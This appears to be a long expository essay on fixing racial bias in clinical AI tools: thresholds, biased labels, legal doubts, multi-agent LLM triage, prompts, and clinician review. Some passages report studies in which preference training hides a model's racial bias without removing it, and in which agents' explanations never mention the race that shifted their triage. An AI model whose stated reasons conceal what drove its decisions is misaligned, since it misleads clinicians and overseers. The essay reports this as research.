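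Suppose a tool screens 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients, and 200 in each group have high needs. The tool flags 200 White patients, 160 of whom have high needs, and 100 Black patients, 60 of whom have high needs. Its sensitivity is therefore 80% for White patients and 30% for Black patients. The other 900 Black patients all receive the same low score, perhaps because their charts contain so little information.

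To reach 80% sensitivity for Black patients, the hospital must find 100 of the 140 patients the tool missed. Those 140 are among 900 people with identical scores, so the hospital has to flag about 643 of the 900 at random. The table compares this with two ways of equalizing the groups' sensitivity at the lower level.

| Rule | White patients flagged | In high need | Black patients flagged | In high need |
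|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 200 | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| Raise Black sensitivity to 80% | 200 | 160 | 743 | 160 |
| Lower White sensitivity to 30% | 75 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Equalized odds at the Black group's level | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Raising sensitivity for Black patients helps 100 more sick people, but only 22% of the flagged Black patients have high need, compared with 80% of the flagged White patients. The hospital may accept that if a flag leads to a short phone call, but it cannot if a flag leads to one of 300 places in a nursing program. Moving 100 of those places from flagged White patients to randomly chosen Black patients would reach about 16 sick Black patients and drop about 80 sick White ones.

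An accurate blood test could identify the sick patients among the 900 unflagged ones without needlessly flagging hundreds of others. The test would overcome the limit because it adds information about each patient that the score and race do not contain.

### Equality by leveling down

The last two rows of the table are examples of leveling down. Both remove the flag from 100 sick White patients and help no Black patient. Equalized odds requires the White group to have the same false positive rate as before but a much lower sensitivity, so the method keeps about 73 of the original 200 flags and assigns about 27 new ones at random to White patients the tool had not flagged. An audit that measures only the difference between the groups would give both rows a perfect score.

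In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many fairness methods equalize groups in this way, because developers usually define fairness as a smaller gap between groups and do not check which groups benefited. They propose minimum rates that every group must reach. A minimum sensitivity of 80% would rule out both leveled-down rules. The hospital would then have to choose between making 643 random flags and obtaining better information.

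Lowering sensitivity for White patients can help sick Black patients if the hospital gives them the freed places. This is not leveling down, because one group gains what the other loses, but people can disagree about whether the trade is fair. In the example, however, the hospital has no good way to find sick Black patients.

### When a new threshold is a full repair

The outcome is very different if the tool ranks Black patients correctly but scores them all too low. For example:

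Suppose a tool scores every Black patient 15 points lower than a White patient with the same need. If the hospital flags White patients above 60 and Black patients above 45, it selects the same patients an unbiased tool would have selected.

Hardt and colleagues work through a case in which a biased score differs from a fair one by a fixed amount for each group. The two groups have the same ROC curve, but a given point on it corresponds to a different threshold in each group. Separate thresholds therefore equalize both error rates without randomizing any decisions or making predictions worse for either group.

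Adjusting outputs can therefore fix some bias from training. Correcting the 15-point shift would leave no gap, whether the shift came from a bad label or a skewed sample. The race multiplier in the old kidney equation could be reversed in the same way, but the bias in pulse oximeters and in the cost label combines a shift with errors that no shift can correct.

The hospital needs a trustworthy measure of need to choose the right constant, but estimating one average requires data from far fewer patients than training a new model.

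### Thresholds fitted to biased records

Analysts usually fit these corrections to recorded outcomes. If the records understate Black patients' illness, the correction will too, and an audit that uses the same records will certify the result. For example:

For example, a hospital might have 200 ill Black patients but have diagnosed only 100 of them. It sets a threshold that catches 80 of those 100, to match its 80% sensitivity for White patients, whose illnesses are all on record. Only 20 of the 100 undiagnosed Black patients score above the threshold, because their charts contain little information. An audit that counts only diagnosed patients reports 80% sensitivity for both groups, but the true figure for Black patients is 50% (100 of 200).

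In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem when cost is the label. A hospital could enforce equalized odds and still select minority patients who are sicker than the majority patients it selects. They warn that this creates "an illusion of fairness". Hardt and colleagues advise developers to choose a reliable outcome, and to post-process only when they can no longer improve the inputs and the data.

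Records can also omit people, such as patients no doctor tested. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, analyzed what happens when one group had to meet a stricter standard to enter the records. Suppose doctors tested Black patients only when their symptoms were severe. The ill Black patients on record would then have unusually high scores, and a threshold that caught 80% of them would catch a smaller share of all ill Black patients.

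Suppose a correction has made sensitivity equal within the records. Kallus and Zhou show that the gap in the whole population is then

Gap = (change in White sensitivity) − (change in Black sensitivity)

where each change is the sensitivity in the population minus the sensitivity in the records. If both groups start at 80% in the records, and the true figures are 78% for White patients and 65% for Black patients, the gap is −2 − (−15) = 13 percentage points.

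Their real data came from New York's stop-and-frisk program, in which police stopped and searched people on the street. They trained a model to predict who was not carrying a weapon, then adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the rate was still 11% for White people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for White Hispanic people. These estimates assume that the people police stopped resembled others of the same race in the same precinct.

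Kallus and Zhou call this "residual unfairness". It differs from the residual gap because a better-fitted correction might remove it. In the correction they provide, the analyst gives more weight to the kinds of patients whom the records underrepresent, then sets the thresholds as before, without changing the model. This requires data on the whole population, and whether someone enters the records must depend only on details that the records contain. The second condition fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell but doesn't record that reason. Reweighting also cannot correct a wrong diagnosis in the records.

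Successful treatment also distorts the records. If a nurse's visits keep a sick patient out of the hospital, the file shows no hospital stay, and the patient looks as if she never needed the visits. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, simulated a school that assigns tutors to struggling students. Before the school adopted a prediction tool, 60% of the minority students who needed a tutor got one, compared with 40% of the majority students who needed one. The tool had equal error rates for the two groups on the recorded grades, but it missed more of the minority students who would have failed without help, because tutoring had turned more of them into recorded successes.

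If tutoring prevented more than half of the failures that would otherwise occur, and the school gave tutors to exactly the students the tool flagged, fewer than 60% of minority students in need would get a tutor. An equalized tool would have left them worse off than before. Mishler and colleagues correct this with post-processing that estimates what would have happened to each student without a tutor and equalizes the error rates on those estimates. The corrected rule still uses only the old flag and the student's group, but building it requires data that explain who received help.

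### Correcting during training instead

A developer who controls the model can build the fairness requirement into training, and there are cases where this works far better. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed one in which group membership predicts the outcome slightly better than the only other input does. With medical labels and numbers filled in, it looks like this:

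In a hypothetical population, half the people have a disease. Race matches disease status 95% of the time, and a blood test matches it 90% of the time in both racial groups. The most accurate yes-or-no model uses race and ignores the test. Its output depends only on race, so post-processing can equalize the error rates only by treating everyone alike, which gives the wrong answer half the time. A model that used only the blood test would have equal error rates and be wrong 10% of the time.

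No real disease follows race this closely, but the example shows how training can destroy information that a later correction would need. The model loses that information when it reduces race and the test result to one yes-or-no answer. If it had instead reported an accurate probability based on both, people of the same race with different test results would have different scores, and post-processing could recover the better rule. Woodworth and colleagues found the same failure in models that report a number but can use only a few inputs. They recommend applying the fairness requirement during training and then correcting the output.

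*Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash, 2021) shows that, under mild conditions, altering patients' data before they enter a trained model can do anything that post-processing a yes-or-no output can do, and sometimes more. Neither method changes the model, but a correction to the input can use the patient's whole chart.

Cruz and Hardt tested how much such examples matter in practice. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, using standard methods and five popular fairness methods that act before or during training. Such comparisons are often unfair because one method starts from a better model, so they removed each fairness constraint by choosing the most accurate thresholds for each group, a step they call unprocessing. They then took the most accurate model for each task and post-processed it to various levels of equality.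 In every case, this model matched or beat all the others.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a constraint works better because it acts earlier. The researchers' explanation is that modern methods already produce nearly optimal scores on tabular data, so the scores retain the information a correction needs. They did not test images or text. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, so those methods can still help produce better scores.

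However, the study measured both accuracy and equality against the recorded labels. In its one medical dataset, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, models predict who will use health services at least ten times in a year. Like cost, that label is a flawed measure of need. The results show that post-processing can equalize errors in predicting the use of care as well as other methods can, but not whether it equalizes errors in predicting need. Fairness methods that act during training would face the same problem.

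Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, make the stage of correction matter even less. They leave the original model unchanged and add a correction that depends on the patient's features x:

New score = old score + T(x)

For a family of models that includes logistic regression, they prove that this gives the same result as penalizing unfairness during training. In their experiments, the two approaches also performed similarly with other kinds of models. This is post-processing, but the limit on rules that use only S and A does not apply, because T can distinguish between two Black patients with the same score. A hospital would need access to the patients' data but not to the vendor's model. If the hospital fitted T to a biased label, the correction would still carry the bias.

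### When biased records are enough

In some cases a fairness constraint can undo bias in the labels even though the developer has only the biased records. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved this for records that lose some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases at random or mark them as negative. For example:

The best possible rule would flag 90 Black patients, of whom 60 are ill and 30 are healthy. But 40 of the ill patients are missing from the records, which leaves 20 ill and 30 healthy. A model that minimizes errors on the records will therefore flag none of these 50.

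Suppose the model must have equal sensitivity in both groups. This rules out a model that flags White patients but no Black patients. If the losses are random, the ill patients who remain on record in each group are a representative sample of all ill patients in that group. A rule that flags 80% of all ill Black patients will also flag about 80% of those on record, so sensitivity measured on the biased records is still correct. Blum and Stangl prove that, if the remaining conditions hold, the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint is the best rule for the true population, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to impose it.

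The proof assumes that both groups have the same true rate of illness, the best rule is equally accurate for both, the labels are not too noisy, and the data is unlimited. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the best available model is fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions.

Akpinar and colleagues tested the theorem with simulated data. They deleted varying shares of the minority group's positive cases, trained a simple model with an equalized odds constraint, and checked how often it agreed with the best possible rule. Agreement averaged 98% with 30,000 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 84% with 300. When the bias was mild and there were 3,000 examples or fewer, a model without the constraint often did better.

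The approach worked poorly when its assumptions failed. When the best rule would flag 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the constrained model matched that rule on only 42% of minority cases. It also did worse as the gap between the groups' labeling error rates grew. Black patients in the care-management study were sicker than White patients, so a constraint that relies on equal rates of illness would fit poorly there. Missed diagnoses are rarely random either. In the earlier example of the 200 ill Black patients, the undiagnosed patients had lower scores than the diagnosed ones, which made the measured sensitivity wrong.

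When the theorem's conditions held, Akpinar and colleagues found that post-processing with group thresholds performed about as well as applying the constraint during training. An output-level constraint can therefore repair a model trained on badly biased records, if the bias is of the kind the theorem assumes.

The repair works because its assumptions add information about the population that the data do not show: cases went missing at random, and illness is equally common in both groups. The size of a constant shift and the weights that Kallus and Zhou use are also facts about a population, and post-processing can make full use of them. But to find the sick patients among the 900 with identical scores, a hospital needs facts about each person, which neither a new threshold nor a constraint during training can supply. Whether a correction adds new information therefore matters more than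 the stage at which it is made.

### Legal doubts about race-specific thresholds

Separate thresholds mean that two patients with the same score can receive different care because of their race. Khodadadian and colleagues note in passing that using a protected trait as an input to a classifier is disparate treatment, the legal term for openly treating people differently because of that trait. US law also recognizes disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more without good reason. Penn and Patty point out that removing a disparate impact can require different rules for different groups, so correcting disparate impact can create disparate treatment.

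The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races on job-related tests. Most hospitals receive federal money, so they are covered by Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Both prohibit racial discrimination, but neither mentions thresholds. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, partly under Title VI. It is unclear how far that reasoning extends to clinical tools.

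A hospital's defense would probably be strongest when it corrects a measured error. It could argue that subtracting a point from a Black patient's oximeter reading gives an accurate result rather than preferential treatment. That argument is harder to make for a threshold chosen to equalize enrollment in a program with few places. A correction like FRAPPÉ's may reduce the risk because it does not need the patient's race at the time of use, although developers still use race to fit it.

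Courts that review racial classifications also ask whether a race-neutral alternative would have worked. A race-specific threshold would be harder to defend if the hospital could have measured skin tone or tested patients for the illness itself.

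## Fairness instructions, hiding race and human review

A hospital that doubts that race-specific thresholds are legal may prefer corrections that apply the same rule to every patient. It can tell a language model to ignore race, delete race from the model's input, or have a clinician check each recommendation. These measures cost little and leave the model unchanged. Whether they work depends on how race influences the recommendation and whether the correction comes before or after that influence.

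### Racial bias in a team of models

Developers now combine several copies of a language model, called agents, into teams. The agents assess the same patient, read one another's answers and reach a joint decision. Developers hope this discussion will cancel out individual mistakes, and *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether it also cancels out racial bias.

The researchers wrote short descriptions of 120 cases from real emergency department records and changed only the patient's race, so that "a 47-year-old male" became a White male in one version and a Black male in another. Each team had five agents, all running the same model. The agents chose a triage level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent) and made five other decisions, such as whether to order tests or admit the patient. They answered independently at first, then revised their answers in two rounds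 after reading one another's. Finally, the same model played the attending physician, read the five answers and made the team's decision.

The researchers compared four team structures. Agents could read all their colleagues' answers, only those of two neighbors in a ring, or only the answer of the agent before them in a chain. In the fourth structure, one central agent read everyone's answers and the others read only the central agent's. The researchers tested each structure with five models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

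Before any discussion, changing the patient's race changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because the models can give different answers to identical text. But chance alone would favor each race about equally often, and when the levels differed, the models rated the Black patient as more urgent 2.4 to 9 times as often as the White patient.

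Discussion did not remove the difference. In all 20 combinations, Black patients received more urgent final triage than White patients on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. The average is small because most patients saw no change and a few moved by a whole level. For example, when all the Qwen3 agents could read one another's answers, the team rated the Black patient as more urgent in 23 of 360 pairs and the White patient as more urgent in 6. Hispanic and Asian patients also received more urgent triage than White patients in nearly every combination, so the models may be reacting to any stated minority race.

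All 20 results come from the same 120 cases, so they are not independent. With Llama, the same setup produced only 14 differences, all toward more urgent care for the Black patient, and these could have come from as few as five cases. The consistent direction is still good evidence of a real effect in these models, but the exact sizes are uncertain.

The racial gap is also small compared with the models' ordinary errors. On the 60 cases the researchers used to check accuracy, the teams' decisions differed from the triage level in the hospital record by an average of 0.7 to 1.0 levels, more than ten times the racial gap. The models more often rated patients as less urgent than the record did, so moving a Black patient up a level sometimes brought the decision closer to the record. Removing the racial gap completely would still leave a hospital with a poor triage tool. But even a small systematic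 gap still matters when resources are scarce, because it always favors the same group, while ordinary errors affect patients of every race.

### Why corrections at the last step failed

Wang and colleagues tried three corrections, two of them only at the final step. The first told the attending model to base its decision only on the clinical facts and to ignore race. The second, called masking, removed the word for the patient's race from the case description that the attending model read, but left the five agents' answers unchanged. The third, called self-correction, warned every agent and the attending model about stereotypes and asked them to make the same decision for otherwise identical patients, whatever their group.

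The table shows how many levels more urgent the Black patient's triage was when all agents could read one another's answers.

| Model | No correction | Fairness instruction | Masking at the final step | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Mistral | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| MedGemma | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.047 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.078 |
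| Llama | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.075 |

Across all 20 combinations, the fairness instruction and masking each moved the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level, sometimes in the wrong direction. One of the cases shows why:

A 47-year-old man has a fever two days after a medical procedure and once survived a cardiac arrest. All five agents assign him level 3 when he is described as White. When he is described as Black, three agents choose level 2 and two choose level 3, but those two switch to level 2 after reading the other agents' answers. The attending model therefore receives unanimous answers in both cases, and it confirms level 3 for the White patient and level 2 for the Black patient.

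By the final step, race had already affected the numbers, so deleting the word "Black" could not change them. Each set of answers was also unanimous and medically defensible, so there were no grounds for the attending model to reject it. Discussion can correct a mistake that only one agent makes, but here most of the agents leaned the same way, and discussion removed the two answers that matched the White patient's.

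Reading the agents' explanations would not have exposed the problem either. In another test, Qwen3 and Mistral agents had to explain each decision. The final triage level differed by race in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

Self-correction acted earlier, on every agent, but it widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4, the average gap across the four structures grew from 0.033 to 0.078 of a level. The experiment does not show why, but a warning about racial disparities draws attention to race and might lead a model to recommend extra care for patients whom others are likely to neglect. That would explain why the gap grew in favor of Black patients.

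### Removing the paired difference without retraining

Other corrections removed the difference without requiring a new model. The simplest was to hide race from every agent from the start. The Black and White versions of the patient then become the same text, so race cannot change the answer. Another correction was to run the team once for each version and average the decisions.

Wang and colleagues prefer a mixed team of five agents, in which four each get a version of the case that gives the patient a different race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and the fifth gets a version that doesn't mention race. The attending model also gets the case without race. The same five versions are used for every patient, so the patient's actual race cannot affect the result.

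The researchers report that mixing reduced the gap by 67% to 94% when all agents could read one another's answers. For mixed teams, they measured the gap between the agent that read the Black version and the agent that read the White version, after the last round of discussion. The figure does not measure a change in the team's decisions, because a mixed team makes only one decision per patient and there is no second decision to compare it with. In the chain, where the agents never shared all five views, the gap between these two agents was larger than the ordinary team's final gap for three of the five models.

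The agents can agree and still be wrong. In one case, the five agents of a mixed team started at levels 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4, and all ended at 3. None of these corrections changed the team's average error by more than 0.04 of a level.

A short derivation shows what such corrections can and cannot do. Let f(x, r) be the triage level that a team gives to a patient with chart x and stated race r. Averaging the Black and White versions gives

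g(x) = [f(x, Black) + f(x, White)] / 2

The stated race r no longer appears, so the paired difference is zero for every chart. Now let H be the patient's real need. Among patients with the same chart, the need gap is

E(H | x, Black) − E(H | x, White)

Neither f nor g appears in this expression. If Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same chart, they will still be sicker after the hospital has averaged, mixed or hidden anything it likes. The limit on post-processing a score applies here too, because the correction adds no information about the patient. For example:

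Two patients arrive short of breath, and both have an oximeter reading of 93%. One is Black, and her true oxygen level is more likely to be dangerously low because oximeters tend to read too high on darker skin. A team that doesn't know either patient's race gives both the same triage level.

Hiding race removes the paired difference in this case, but it also removes a clue that the reading may be wrong. A measurement of her skin tone would be a better clue than race, and a blood test would show whether the reading is correct.

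### Instructions that change the answer

Instructions can work better when the model that makes the original decision receives them. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, wrote two epilepsy cases and gave each to six leading models of late 2025. One version described a wealthy American man and the other a poor woman from Latin America. They did not vary race, so the results concern social bias in general. The added instruction asked the model to imagine the irrelevant facts were different and to remove them before deciding.

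The table shows how often each model correctly diagnosed epilepsy in ten attempts per version.

| Model | Without the instruction: man / woman | With the instruction: man / woman |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% / 0% | 10% / 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 30% | 100% / 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% / 0% | 80% / 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 20% / 0% |

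The average gap fell from 45 to 27 percentage points, but the gap narrowed in only three models and widened in the other three. With the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 diagnosed both patients correctly every time. Grok 4.1's gap narrowed mostly because the model became much worse at diagnosing the man. In the treatment case, the average gap fell from 25 to 8 points, and GPT-5.2 again reached 100% for both patients.

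These results are striking, but they come from only two invented cases with extreme descriptions. The woman in the diagnosis case, for example, was undocumented and wore dirty clothes. Still, a model that answers correctly once it ignores those details must already have had the necessary medical knowledge. An instruction can correct that kind of failure, but it can't supply a diagnosis that the model would miss in every patient.

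In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether fairness instructions reduce racial associations in language models. They had models sort words such as "compliant" and "resistant" between White and Black patients, and scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 1 is a completely stereotyped sorting. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.945 to 0.048 when the researchers told it to be fair and impartial. In another experiment, GPT-4o reviewed DeepSeek-V3's answers on all 24 topics in the study, most of which did not concern race, and lowered the average score by 0.474.

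It is unclear whether a better score on this test means better medical advice. Jia and colleagues state that stronger stereotyped associations predicted more discriminatory choices, but the odds ratios they report are below 1 (0.166 for race), which means that stronger associations predicted less discriminatory choices. They suggest that obvious stereotypes trigger a model's safety training and subtler ones do not. If so, a lower score could accompany more biased decisions. The test also forces the model to assign every word to one group or the other, which doctors would not ask it to do.

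Developers can also give a model reference material to consult. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, connected DeepSeek V3 to a web search and a library of real cases with experts' lists of likely diagnoses. They gave it ten emergency cases, changed the patient's race, and checked where the experts' top three diagnoses appeared in the model's list. With these sources, the average difference in rank between racial groups fell from 0.26 to 0.16 places. The number of statistically significant differences rose from none to one in 60 comparisons, which could easily be chance.

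DeepSeek V3 had little measurable racial bias on this task before retrieval was added, so the test could show little improvement. The system also gave the library 90% of the weight in its answer, and the researchers do not rule out that the library contained the test cases. If it did, the model could have copied the experts' list regardless of the patient's race. Retrieval is more promising when a model relies on outdated medicine, such as a race-adjusted kidney formula, because a current guideline supplies the missing fact. But a library describes diseases and treatments, so it cannot reveal an illness missing from a patient's record.

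### Bias that preference training hides

Training a model on human preferences often has the same aim as a fairness instruction, but it changes the model itself. Two studies from outside medicine suggest that this training can hide a bias without removing it.

Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models text with the same meaning in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. When asked to judge the writers, the models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical criminal cases, were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. Models trained on human feedback gave much more positive descriptions when asked about Black people openly, but that training did not remove the prejudice against the dialect.

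Sun and colleagues (2025) found a possible reason by comparing models before and after alignment training. The aligned models showed less bias when questions mentioned race explicitly, but more bias in indirect word-association tests. In the aligned models, the words "black" and "white" were less likely to activate the concept of race when the context was ambiguous. The researchers argue that when a model does not represent race internally, its training to treat races fairly does not take effect. Strengthening the model's internal representation of race reduced the bias in the indirect tests.

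Neither study tested medical advice. A patient who describes her symptoms to a chatbot in African American English might get worse advice than one who reports the same symptoms in standard English, but that would need testing. An audit that only adds "Black" or "White" to a case written in standard English would not detect this difference.

### Models that infer race from images and notes

Wang and colleagues could hide race completely because they had inserted it as a single word. Real medical data contain many other clues to race. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) is the later published version of this work.

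On chest X-rays, the models could distinguish Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99, and they did almost as well on X-rays from other hospitals. Doctors cannot see race in these images, and the researchers could not find a simple explanation for the models' performance. Body mass index predicted race barely better than guessing (AUC 0.55), and the diseases on record did little better (0.57 to 0.61). The models could still identify race in cropped or blurred images. The clues appeared to be spread across the whole image, so there is no obvious part a hospital could erase to hide race.

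A model can encode race without being trained to. Researchers took a model trained only to detect disease, froze its weights, and added a new final layer to predict race from the model's internal representation of each X-ray. This layer achieved an AUC of 0.86. The disease model had therefore encoded information about race, but this result doesn't show that it used that information to detect disease.

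AI models cannot predict race equally well from every kind of medical image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models trained on heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately, and their race predictions generalized poorly to other institutions. The researchers think the models relied on characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data, not on race itself. Hiding race may therefore work better for some data than for others, and a hospital can test its own data by training a model to predict race from it.

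Written notes contain similar clues to a patient's race. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, collected nurses' notes on nearly 58,000 Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. They deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" and, in the New York notes, neighborhoods and telephone area codes. Their best models could still tell Black patients from White patients, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, but the 42 physicians who read the redacted notes could not.

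Some of the clues were medically relevant, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others suggest that the nurses described or examined Black and White patients differently. Mentions of bruising, redness and pale skin pointed to White patients, perhaps because staff were less likely to notice these signs on darker skin. Descriptions of patients as "very difficult" or "very demanding" appeared more often in notes about Black patients. The models still identified race much better than chance after the researchers removed the strongest clues.

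Redacting race from clinical notes is a weak defense when the label is biased, because a model can still infer race from the rest of the note. Suppose doctors gave Black patients less pain relief than White patients with the same injuries, and a developer trains a model to predict those treatment decisions. The model can predict them more accurately by inferring which patients are Black. In a simulation, Adam and colleagues showed that models trained on redacted notes continue existing biases in treatment.

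Deleting medically irrelevant details from prompts may still help when a language model gives them too much weight. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) added positive or negative versions of 32 patient characteristics to emergency cases. Certain words changed the models' assessments of severity in both the positive and negative versions. A hospital that knows which details have this effect can remove them from every prompt. It should still keep race in its own records, because otherwise nobody can compare the model's outputs across racial groups.

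### Clinicians who receive biased advice

Hospitals often rely on a doctor or nurse to catch the model's errors. In the care-management study, doctors seemed to correct little of the bias in the model's scores. Those doctors had many reasons for their choices, but experiments can isolate the effect of the model's advice.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and the clinician chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers assigned the man's race at random. They also trained a language model, GPT-2, to recommend calling the police more often for Black men and Muslim men.

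Without AI advice, the clinicians showed no detectable racial bias. When they received the biased model's advice on what to do, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a White man. People without clinical training reacted in almost the same way.

The clinicians did better when the same biased model only flagged a call for "risk of violence" and left the decision to them. The odds ratio was 1.12 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.65), which is compatible with no bias, but also with a bias as large as the one that direct recommendations produced. The evidence is clearer that clinicians stopped following the biased model when it used flags, although they still gave some weight to flags from an unbiased one.

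This way of presenting advice works by leaving the decision to the clinician, so it can only be as fair as the clinician's own judgment. That judgment was fair in this experiment. But Black patients have long received less care for pain, so a clinician who ignores a biased model's advice on pain treatment could still make a biased decision.

### Explanations, citations and warnings

Regulators have hoped that clinicians will spot a faulty model if they can see how it reached its answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial of 457 hospital clinicians (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). The clinicians judged whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models the researchers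 had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray behind each prediction.

| Advice | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, which was not a statistically significant difference. The data are consistent with a benefit of up to 7 points, but that is still less than the 11 points lost.

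The planted biases did not involve race. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted features such as bone density instead of the lungs. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* describes another that predicted heart failure in overweight people and highlighted their body fat. Racial bias would probably be harder to spot than these unusually visible mistakes, because a doctor cannot see race in an X-ray and the clues models use are spread over the whole image.

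Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

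Training physicians to use AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians with such training could consult a language model's recommendations. Those who received some flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received only correct ones.

A citation can make wrong advice more persuasive. Advice from a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). But physicians whose first answer was correct resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no citation, and only 35% when it had one. This matters for race because a model can cite papers, still in circulation, that recommend race-adjusted formulas.

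These percentages give a sense of how much protection a reviewer might provide:

Suppose a model gives wrong advice to 20% of Black patients and 10% of White patients, and the doctors would have decided correctly on their own. If they resist 92% of the wrong advice, 1.6% of Black patients and 0.8% of White patients still get the wrong care. If they resist only 35%, the figures are 13% and 6.5%.

Good reviewers shrink the gap from 10 percentage points to less than 1. But Black patients still suffer twice as many errors, and the gap would be wider if doctors were less likely to question bad advice about them.

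Warnings about specific answers look more useful than general explanations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, serious errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

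The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error. They could plausibly detect a wrong diagnosis, but are less likely to detect a racial bias they share. All five models that Wang and colleagues tested showed racial bias in the same direction, and each answer was defensible by itself. A panel of such models could give a green light to both the Black patient's triage level and the White patient's. To catch the difference, the warning system would have to rerun each case with the race changed and alert the doctor if the recommendation changed.

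One trial has found that AI advice can help doctors without adding a racial gap. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with possible heart trouble, played by either a White man or a Black woman. After the physicians consulted GPT-4, their accuracy rose by similar amounts, from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. GPT-4 gave similar advice whatever the patient's stated race or sex, so the trial did not test whether physician review can correct biased advice.

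Doctors have one advantage over a fairness instruction or a masked prompt because they can find out more about the patient. A doctor who only reads the model's recommendation and the same chart is unlikely to notice an illness that the chart leaves out. A doctor who examines the patient, asks about unrecorded symptoms or orders a blood test can find it and overrule the model for that patient without changing the advice for anyone else.

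## Changing the labels, the data or the model

Developers who go back to the labels or the data can learn something that improves the model for every patient, though this usually costs much more than a blood test, which gives a doctor information about one patient. But some changes made at this stage add no new information, and these have many of the same limits as changing the threshold.

### A better label

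The most direct way to fix a faulty proxy label is to replace it. The manufacturer of the care-management tool did this using diagnoses it already had, which reduced its measure of excess illness among Black patients by 84%. If the illness has not been diagnosed, someone has to create a new label.

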